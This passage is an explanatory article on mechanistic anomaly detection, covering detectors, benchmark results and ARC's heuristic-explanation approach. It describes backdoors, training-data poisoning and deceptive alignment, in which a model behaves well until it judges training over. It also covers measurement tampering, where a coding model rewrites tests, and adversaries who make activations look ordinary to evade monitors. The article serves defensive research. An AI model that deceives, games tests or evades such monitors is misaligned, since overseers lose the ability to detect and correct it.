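# Can Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Withstand an Adversary?

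## What a mechanistic anomaly is, and who might try to hide one

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a line of AI safety research on flagging when a neural network produces an output through a different internal mechanism from the one it uses on trusted data, even if the output looks normal. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the idea in 2022. Other groups have since built detectors and tested them, mostly on models with planted faults. How well the detectors work against an adversary is a separate question, but they matter most when someone, or the model itself, has reason to make the unusual mechanism look ordinary.

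The standard example comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written by Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Suppose it predicts footage of an undisturbed diamond. The diamond may stay where it is, or a robber may take it and either tamper with the cameras or leave a good fake in its place. The predicted footage is the same either way, so studying it more closely does not help. Christiano proposes examining the reason for the prediction instead. On past inputs where the diamond certainly stayed put, the model predicts a steady image for some normal reason, roughly that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.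 For a new input, the defender checks whether that reason still applies.

A theft that leaves the diamond visible on camera seems bound to change the reason it appears there. If the robber hacks the cameras, they no longer record light from the diamond. If the robber swaps in a copy that is accurate to the last atom, the cameras work as usual, but the arrangement of atoms has lasted because someone disturbed it enormously and then rebuilt it, not because it resists small disturbances. Christiano adds that if a robber could act so that the diamond kept appearing for the fully normal reason, we could plausibly define that act as not stealing the diamond. This settles part of the problem by definition, and it is much less clear that the inside of a neural network offers the same protection as the physics of a vault.

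### The task

The defender starts with a function f, usually a neural network, or a network combined with some property of its output such as "the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe". The defender also has a trusted set of inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally and for normal reasons. The defender must then sort new inputs into normal and anomalous. In a post on possible experiments, Erik Jenner and several collaborators point out that the defender may have some of these untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels showing which are anomalous. With labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning, training a classifier on examples of both kinds.

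Christiano gives a quantitative version. Let f output a number that varies around its average, E[f], on the trusted set. For a new input x′, he asks how much of the deviation f(x′) − E[f] the reasons for f's variation on the trusted set explain, and how much comes from something new. This question is only as precise as the word "reasons", which has no generally accepted definition in the field. Jenner and collaborators call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. For now, researchers mostly work from examples where nearly everyone would agree that two mechanisms differ.

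A mechanistic anomaly is different from a strange input. Mark Xu, an ARC researcher interviewed by Filan (2023), describes a factory that measures every widget it makes and discards any that lies several standard deviations from the average, without needing to know what a bad widget is. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to the reasoning that leads to a model's output. Suppose a model learned to add in training and later receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them with the usual algorithm, the input is odd but the mechanism is normal, so Xu would not want the detector to flag it.

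The reverse case is the dangerous one. Xu and Filan discuss a model that checks every day whether day 50 has arrived, and acts against its users if it has. Training covers only the first 40 days. The request on day 50 may look as ordinary as any before it, but the explanation of the model's good behavior in training had to include the check always finding that day 50 had not arrived, which is no longer true. Xu concedes that flagging every such change would raise too many alarms, since a model trained before 2024 would also encounter the date 2024 for the first time. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, accepts some unnecessary alarms of this kind. The hope is that every bad output has an unusual reason, even though many unusual reasons are harmless.

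Experiments can unintentionally blur the distinction between inputs and mechanisms. The research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" models that behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. The group acknowledges in its *MAD research update* that a detector could score perfectly on the original test just by noticing the word "Alice" or "Bob", without detecting any difference in mechanism. It later built a harder version that replaced each name with a varied set of names.

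Three test cases recur in this literature.

- **Backdoors.** A backdoor is a planted behavior that stays dormant until a particular input feature, the trigger, appears. In the illustration that Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use, an image classifier answers "airplane" either because it responds to the features of an airplane or because it responds to a planted checkerboard pattern.
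- **Measurement tampering.** This means making the measurements of an outcome look good without making the outcome good, as when a coding model rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into Python code, in which a program may remove the diamond from a list and also overwrite the functions that report whether it is there.
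- **Deceptive behavior.** The central worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves other aims, which it would pursue once it is safe to do so. Researchers cannot reliably obtain models that deceive in natural settings, and Keenan and colleagues give this as the reason for studying backdoored models in their place.

### Who might do the hiding

The weakest adversary can only choose the model's inputs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, study a typical case. An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client or a web browser, and an attacker plants instructions in the text that those tools return. This attacker cannot change the model, so the attack has to use mechanisms the model already contains. Even so, researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes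 find inputs that produce harmful behavior while the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input, stay within their usual range.

Someone who builds or alters the model has far more freedom, because they can shape the unusual mechanism before anyone runs a detector. They need not work at an AI company. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers an extreme case, in which the attacker can rewrite the model in any way, so long as it almost always behaves as before.

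The last adversary is the trained model itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats a deceptively aligned model as a model with a backdoor that nobody planted. The backdoor came from ordinary training, so the analysis treats the training process as the attacker. The trigger could be any clue from which the model concludes that training is over, not only a fixed pattern like a checkerboard. ARC acknowledges that such an adversary is hard to reason about, because an adversary with no constraints always wins and any particular constraint that a theorist imposes may be unrealistic.

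These adversaries also differ in whether they know the detector. An adaptive adversary does, and designs the anomaly to get past it. Most published tests do not include one, so high scores in this area usually come from tests against opponents who were not trying to avoid the detector. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or misbehaving agents in records of their actions, and found that only one tested adaptive attackers. Their audit was not a systematic review and did not cover detectors that read a model's internals.

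### Recognizing a trigger or inspecting a model at rest

A defender can examine a model before anyone uses it and try to determine whether it contains a backdoor. ARC calls this inspecting the model "at rest". Alternatively, the defender can check each input at run time and decide whether it is a trigger. Christiano expected the run-time task to be "radically easier", because the attacker can't use the trigger without showing it to the defender.

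Theoretical results give this some support. In 2022 the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal. Christiano and colleagues cite this result as the reason they built their own formal game around run-time detection. The cryptographers also found a run-time defense against their construction. It averages the model's answers over random perturbations of the input, and it works if the model is smooth enough, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer much.

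Those impossibility results concern the worst case, and inspection at rest made practical progress in 2026. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research toward a scanner for open-weight models. In November, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. Some attempts to defeat the method succeed, although Khilar still found traces of the trigger in the weights of models trained to conceal it.

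Unlike inspection, run-time detection raises an alarm when the model is already in the situation where it may do harm. The Alignment Research Center suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. But it admits that even a short shutdown could be catastrophic in some high-stakes settings, and that sometimes nobody will be able to judge the flagged case correctly.

### What the scores mean

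A detector assigns each input a score, and researchers usually summarize its quality with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the anomaly and S⁻ is the score of the normal case. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The measure is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold. Running a detector does require a threshold, which determines its recall and false positive rate. Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags.

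A false positive rate of 1% sounds strict. Apply it to a million normal inputs and one anomaly, and the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms for at most one catch. The general rule gives the precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. If anomalies make up a fraction π of all cases, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect on one of their own detectors. Its AUROC was 0.879, which many papers would report as a good result, but when 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

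A monitor can have a high AUROC and still have a recall of zero at its alarm threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that reads an agent's activations and predicts whether the agent will obey planted instructions. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the monitor clearly ranked cases better than it caught them. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check and makes ten independent checks during one harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

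More trusted data can help with rare anomalies. Xu argues that with a million trusted inputs, a detector that flags only what it has never seen should have a false positive rate of around one in a million. That rate would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the example above to about one. Gao gives a formula for the data needed to certify such a rate. To certify a false positive rate of at most α with error probability δ, the defender needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) independent normal cases. At 95% confidence, that means 59 cases for a rate of 5% and about three million for a rate of one in a million. Both arguments assume that new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones, which is often untrue in deployment. Thresholds that Gao set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. Neither argument covers recall, which is what an adversary tries to lower. If only one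 input in a million is anomalous, the adversary only has to get one score below the threshold.

### Four views on a detector that lasts

Researchers disagree about what a detector should measure if it is to survive such an adversary. Supporters of statistical detectors measure how far a model's activations lie from those on the trusted set, and expect a different mechanism to shift them detectably. ARC would instead find an explanation of the model's behavior on trusted data and flag any input where that explanation no longer accounts for the output. Keenan and colleagues test whether an output responds to small changes in the model's weights the way trusted outputs do. The most demanding view, which draws on theoretical work by Christiano and colleagues, is that inspecting the finished model is not enough against a sufficiently capable adversary, and that the defender also needs to know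 how the model was made.

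## The case for statistical detectors on activations

The main advantage of statistical detectors is that researchers can build and test them now. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and collaborators argue more broadly for this kind of empirical work. ARC hopes to define the "reasons" for an output before it builds a detector, whereas Jenner and collaborators would rather start with a collection of test cases, make them steadily harder, and improve detectors against them with standard machine learning methods. They expect benchmarks to be easier to create for anomaly detection than for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms what the parts of a network do, because anomaly detection benchmarks don't need to measure understanding. Neighboring fields such as backdoor detection already have attacks to test against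 and methods to borrow. If ARC's theory leads to a practical algorithm, researchers will need baselines to compare it with.

A statistical detector on activations is the natural place to start. The defender runs the trusted set through the model, records the activations and summarizes them with a few statistics. Scoring a new input then adds little to the computation the model already performs. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, calibrated such a detector on 200 clean examples and measured a slowdown of less than 0.1%. The defender needs no examples of anomalies and no explanation of what the model is doing. The approach does assume that anomalous inputs produce internal behavior that is a statistical outlier, a hypothesis that Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) state in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection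 for "Quirky" Language Models*.

### Mahalanobis distance

The standard anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the trusted data, relative to how those data vary. For example, suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One new input has activations (2, 2) and another has (1.5, −1.5).

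The input (2, 2) follows the trusted pattern, in which both activations are high together, while (1.5, −1.5) breaks it. Ordinary distance doesn't account for this pattern, so it puts (2, 2) farther from the mean, at 2.8 compared with 2.1. Mahalanobis distance does account for it. We can compute it here by replacing the two activations with their sum and difference, which are uncorrelated, and measuring each in standard deviations. The sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8, so its standard deviation is about 1.95. The difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. For (2, 2), the sum is 4 and the difference is 0, which gives a distance of about 2.1. For (1.5, −1.5), the sum is 0 and the difference is 3, which gives about 6.7, so (1.5, −1.5) is the more anomalous input by this measure.

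With any number of activations, the formula is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds every variance and every covariance between pairs. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ does the work of the sums and differences above. It gives little weight to directions in which trusted inputs vary a lot and great weight to directions in which they hardly vary. This suits the task, because an unusual mechanism might produce activations that are each within their normal range but combine in a way that trusted inputs never do.

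Σ is hard to estimate. A layer of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations, so the matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, and if there are fewer trusted inputs than activations, the estimate has no inverse. Some detectors therefore ignore the correlations and keep only the variances. This takes little compute, but in the example it would give the ordinary distances again, and so the wrong order.

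### Other scores and other features

Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted data as one cloud around a center. If trusted activations form two tight clusters, a point halfway between them lies near the overall mean and gets a low anomaly score, even though no trusted activations are close to it. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing the density of trusted points around the new point with the density around its nearest trusted neighbors. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means the new point's surroundings are much sparser than its neighbors'.

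Both scores can run on features other than raw activations. Activations record what the model has computed, including things that play no part in its answer. Attribution features estimate what mattered for the answer. For each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), the defender asks how the output would change if the head's activation on this input, a, were replaced by its average, ā. Running the model again for every head would be slow, so attribution patching uses a linear approximation:

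change in output ≈ (ā − a)ᵀ ∂y/∂a

Here y is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and one backward pass gives the gradients for every head. The detector scores the vector of estimated effects as it would score activations. Johnston and colleagues also used a variant called probe shift, which estimates how the same kind of edit affects a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

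Detectors can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, so that a different mechanism would activate different features. The simplest anomaly score counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set.

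A defender can do better by waiting to collect a batch of unlabeled test data. EleutherAI calls this the "offline" setting, while in the "online" setting the detector must score each input as it arrives. In an idealized example with bell-shaped data, an anomaly shifts the activations by three standard deviations in only one of 4,096 directions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages 4,096 and typically varies by about 90, while the shift adds only about 9. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score would be about 0.53, barely better than guessing. If half of a large batch has the same shift, however, the variance of the batch along that direction rises from 1 to about 3.25, which makes the direction easy to identify. Scoring inputs along that direction alone would give an AUROC of about 0.98.

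The "quantum entropy" score uses this effect. It rescales the test data so that trusted data would have variance 1 in every direction, then finds the direction with the most excess variance and combines the distance along it with the Mahalanobis distance. The method depends on anomalies that recur and resemble each other. EleutherAI points out that the advantage may disappear if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples of them, and a batch doesn't help against a model that misbehaves only once, with catastrophic results.

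### Alice, Bob and the early results

The main test bed for these detectors comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models on twelve sets of yes-or-no style questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and to follow a fixed but faulty rule if it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts an addition result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, and says a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive. The setup is useful because Bob is often right by accident, so the same answer can come from a sound method or a bad one.

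Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This was meant to imitate cases where people can verify a model's work on easy problems but need the detector on hard ones. The researchers trained a probe on each layer, combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question, and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the average for the trusted questions. The best versions reached an average AUROC of 0.95, and scores were close to perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned two ways of answering.

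In 2024 EleutherAI repeated the exercise with Mistral 7B, using the harder version with varied names. The 2023 method did significantly worse on the new data. Plain activations with Mahalanobis distance had the best average online score, 0.87, and quantum entropy had the best average offline score, 0.94. Activations with Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on most tasks but only 0.57 on natural language inference, where the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

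Attribution seemed more mechanistic than plain activations because it estimates causes rather than recording states, but it did not consistently beat them. It typically scored around 0.9 on the easy tasks, where activations were close to perfect, though it did far better than activations on natural language inference, where one version reached 0.93. The attribution features may have left out the relevant part of the network. When EleutherAI swapped activations between matched Alice and Bob prompts, it found that a connection between the last two feed-forward blocks (layers 30 and 31) played a large role in switching between the two behaviors on several tasks. Patching attention heads could not have revealed that connection. A detector could not use the swapping method, because swapping requires known anomalies.

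EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis detector on images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. The detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images.

### What Johnston and colleagues found

The fullest study of these detectors is by Johnston and colleagues (2025). They used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained only hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, so it shared no names or questions with the trusted set. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each task. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks for the main detectors, all of which are online except quantum entropy.

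| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance without correlations | not reported | 0.729 |
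| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Some other methods did worse. One measured how much the model's answer shifted when the prompt suggested the answer was "no". It scored 0.506 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements scored 0.642.

A result from Johnston and colleagues supports the central claim of mechanistic anomaly detection. They also scored the questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, where the model's method cannot be inferred from its output. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.828 on those questions, slightly higher than the 0.790 on questions where the answers differ, so the detector was not just reacting to wrong answers.

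Performance depended far more on the task than on the choice of detector. The next table gives the online detectors' average AUROC on each task, with the best detector's score in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
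| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| City population | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

Some of the low scores arose because Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on hemisphere, natural language inference or science questions, which left little for a detector to find. The Llama averages in the first table include these tasks, and excluding them raises the average for activations with Mahalanobis distance from 0.74 to about 0.86. Also, nearly all the easy science questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even normal test inputs looked unlike the trusted set.

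The results on population and sentiment are harder to explain, because Llama did learn Bob's rules there and the detectors still mostly performed near chance. Population had the same imbalance of answers as the science questions, but detectors still worked on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues do not know whether more capable models are harder to monitor in general or whether this result is specific to the two models they chose.

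With activations and Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, adding names improved the AUROC only on modular addition and lowered it by a large amount on many other tasks. This supports the authors' suspicion that detectors had been relying on the name labels in the original test, so the 0.95 from 2023 probably overstates how well they detected a different way of answering. Modular addition raises a similar doubt about the newer results, because detectors scored very well on it even though Mistral barely learned to behave differently for Bob. The detectors may have been separating two groups of names rather than two mechanisms.

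Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests. In low-stakes use, a developer might use alarms to remove suspicious examples from training data or to choose which cases a person reviews. A missed anomaly does little harm there because similar ones will turn up later, so even a weak detector can be useful if it does better than picking cases at random.

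### Newer detectors

Researchers have since tried several improvements to the basic method, with mixed results. Min and colleagues look at how activations change from one layer to the next rather than at the activations themselves. For each layer, they compute a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. They then compute a second distance across the layers' scores, this time accounting for correlations, so that small deviations in many layers can add up. Combining layers matters because the strongest backdoor signal appeared mostly in late layers in Gemma 2 but more often in middle layers in Llama 3.

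The evaluation covered 56 combinations of four models, seven kinds of backdoor and two harmful behaviors. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs got past the detector on average. On Llama 3 the figure was 4.2%, or 9.4% including a model that was left out because it misbehaved even without the trigger. But the false positive rate was 12.5% to 15.7%, so the detector blocked at least one ordinary request in eight. The calibration examples also had to match the use. A general set of instructions, for example, did not work for an email assistant.

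*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of too many dimensions. Its method sorts safe inputs into clusters with similar sparse-autoencoder features, then measures a new input's distance from the nearest cluster using only a small part of the dictionary. It is designed to detect unsafe content such as toxic text, which is not quite the same as an unusual mechanism, but like a mechanistic anomaly detector, it learns only from normal data. Across five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best version averaged an AUROC of 0.909, against 0.893 for plain Mahalanobis distance.

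The gap is wider at a fixed alarm threshold. With 5% false positives, plain Mahalanobis distance caught 41% to 64% of unsafe cases on those five models, and the newer method caught 45% to 72%. Both are useful for choosing which cases to review, since a random 5% sample would catch only 5% of them. A classifier trained on labeled unsafe examples did much better, catching more than 90%.

Harmless but unfamiliar inputs are a more serious problem. When Chen and colleagues added ordinary text from two unfamiliar sources to the test, the AUROC of one version of their detector fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the harmless unfamiliar text as more anomalous than the unsafe text. Adjusting the scores with labels for 1% of the unsafe and unfamiliar data brought the AUROC back above 0.96, but a defender who has never seen an anomaly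 does not have those labels.

Thresholds have the same weakness. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They set thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with benign and malicious examples, had a false alarm rate of 11.6% to 27.2% on the real prompts, depending on the model. Recalibrating on real traffic controlled false alarms better, but also showed that the detectors mostly missed some types of attack despite a high AUROC.

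A defender can try to separate novelty from misbehavior by comparing the suspect model with a second model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) requires the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need only a public model that they can assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure where the two models still disagree. Because the ordinary prompts do not include the trigger, the clean model never learns the hidden behavior.

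In one test, the suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. These prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored about 4. A backdoor that required two conditions was much harder to distinguish, with triggering prompts scoring 7 and near misses 4. Haselhorst and colleagues intend the method mainly for auditing a finished model, by ranking a large collection of prompts and reading the highest-scoring ones.

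### Many detectors, few independent alarms

Since many detectors are available, an obvious plan is to run several and raise an alarm if any of them fires. If two detectors each miss 30% of anomalies, only 9% get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% do when they miss the same ones. In that case, the second detector adds little except its own false alarms.

Johnston and colleagues' results are closer to the bad case. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, and at 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. These correlations compare overall performance, so they show that the detectors fail on the same tasks, but not that they miss the same inputs. Johnston and colleagues still suspect that most detectors built on activations draw the same distinctions.

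Attribution is the partial exception. Its correlation with the Mahalanobis detector was 0.60, and in a number of cases it did modestly better than chance where activations did not. Simple combinations of the two still failed to produce a better detector overall. Compared with using activations alone, averaging the two scores in EleutherAI's 2024 tests raised the AUROC on natural language inference from 0.57 to 0.91 but lowered it on the hemisphere task from 0.99 to 0.85. The overall average fell from 0.87 to 0.84. A defender who knew which detector to trust on each task could keep the gains and avoid the losses, but learning that requires labeled anomalies.

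A defender without such labels therefore gains little extra safety from adding another score on the same activations. An adversary who makes the activations look ordinary to one of these detectors may well have evaded most of the others. A signal from elsewhere, such as the response to weight changes that Keenan and colleagues measure, is more likely to catch cases that these detectors miss.

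## The case for detectors that check an explanation

ARC uses the example of a diamond in a vault to argue for checking the mechanism itself, and not only the activations it produces. If a robber can copy how the scene looks but not the normal reason it looks that way, a detector that compares reasons does not depend on which details the robber copied. This matters to ARC because it wants a method that holds in the worst case and keeps working as models become more capable.

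In *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman gives two reasons why outlier detection on activations may fall short. First, it doesn't weight directions by their influence on the model's behavior, so it can react strongly to differences that don't matter. Second, it works best when the anomaly is a linear function of the activations, which isn't guaranteed. Neyman gives the product of three activations as an example of a feature a detector might need instead.

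Suppose that on trusted inputs, three activations each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability and any two are independent, but the product of all three is always +1. Their means are 0, their variances are 1 and their correlations are 0, so all eight combinations have a Mahalanobis distance of √3, including the four with product −1, which never occur in the trusted data. If the model's good behavior depends on the product, any explanation of that behavior has to include it, and a detector built on the explanation would react when the product is −1.

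### Explanations that nobody has to read

One explanation is that a model predicts a steady image because training rewarded accurate predictions and real diamonds stay where they are. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation. It describes how the weights came about, so it can't distinguish one output of the finished model from another. But the weights alone determine what the model does with an input, so there should also be a mechanistic explanation, which refers only to the weights and the kind of inputs the model receives. ARC is looking for a mechanistic explanation.

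Unlike most interpretability research, the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not require an explanation that a person can understand. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is a text in a formal language that an algorithm uses to estimate what the network does. The text may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable.

A proof would be the safest explanation, but Christiano does not expect anyone to prove from the weights of a complex predictor that objects in its predictions usually persist. ARC settles for heuristic arguments, which are structured estimates that further considerations can revise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, build them on a default assumption. When we know nothing about how X relates to Y, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

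E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y]

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below one million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability about 0.0785. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 0.0785², or about 0.0062, which gives roughly 6,160 pairs. But when x is a prime above 2, x + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes then lowers the estimate somewhat. Together, these corrections multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, giving roughly 8,140 pairs, compared with the true count of 8,169.

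The same default fails badly for primes that differ by 1. It again gives an estimate of about 6,160 pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Heuristic arguments are defeasible, meaning that one overlooked connection can invalidate the whole estimate. But they are much easier to find than proofs, because they only have to account for the connections somebody has noticed, while a proof has to rule out every other connection.

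ARC would like a single program, a heuristic estimator, that could process any such argument. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments and always return a best guess, which would change as people add arguments, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator with all six. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), a Harvard thesis written mostly at ARC, Gabriel Wu adds that selectively chosen arguments might lead even a good estimator to an arbitrary wrong answer.

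The estimator also must not generalize from examples. Suppose a circuit with 20 input bits outputs either 0 or 1, and has output 1 on all 100 inputs tried so far. A sampling estimate of its average output is 1. Under Wu's rule, an estimator with no information about the circuit's structure counts those 100 outputs as 1 and each of the other 1,048,476 as one half, so its estimate is 0.50005.

ARC wants the estimate to change only when an argument identifies something in the model that causes the good behavior. This would be a strange way to reason for most purposes, and Wu grants that inductive arguments are often more convincing. It makes more sense against a deceptive model, which would behave well on any number of training examples.

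### Carrying averages through a network

Covariance propagation is the simplest version of this idea that works on neural networks. It starts with a summary of how the inputs vary and calculates how each layer changes that summary, instead of running the network on many inputs.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate it by estimating the mean of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. If we track only the averages, the first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate for the product is 0. This is wrong because it ignores that z₂ appears in both factors, so they tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance is 1, the variance of z₂. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the exact mean is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

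Wu works through the same method for a standard network. Each layer multiplies the activations by a matrix A and adds a vector b, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The method describes the activations at each layer as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. The linear part of a layer changes these exactly:

μ → Aμ + b  Σ → AΣAᵀ

For the ReLU, an activation with mean m and standard deviation s gets the new mean

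m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. An activation with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, comes out with a mean of about 0.40. There is a similar but longer calculation for the covariances.

After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the true distribution is no longer Gaussian. The method's heuristic step is to replace it with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances before moving to the next layer. This discards every relationship that means and covariances cannot express, including the kind of three-way product in the toy case above. Cumulant propagation, a more general version, tracks three-way and higher-order relationships but requires more computation.

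Methods like these can handle rare events much better than sampling can. Wu's example is a unit that gives a positive output only when a standard normal input exceeds 10, which happens about once in 10²³ inputs. No feasible number of samples would distinguish it from a unit that always outputs zero, but the formula gives its small positive average directly. Backdoors with rare triggers and models that misbehave only at a single opportunity pose the same kind of problem for a defender.

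A network has too many pairs of activations for all their covariances to matter equally. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a version of the estimator that needs less computation. In this version, an argument is a list of the pairs worth tracking, and the estimator treats all other pairs as independent. This gives one concrete picture of an explanation as a list of connections that produce the behavior. However, because this version uses only some of the covariances, it can return impossible results, such as a negative average for the square of a real number.

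### From an explanation to an alarm

Wu gives the simplest form of the detector. Write G(X | π) for the estimate of X given an explanation π. On the trusted set, the model guards the diamond and earns a reward of 1, so the defender searches for a π with

G(average reward on the trusted set | π) ≈ 1

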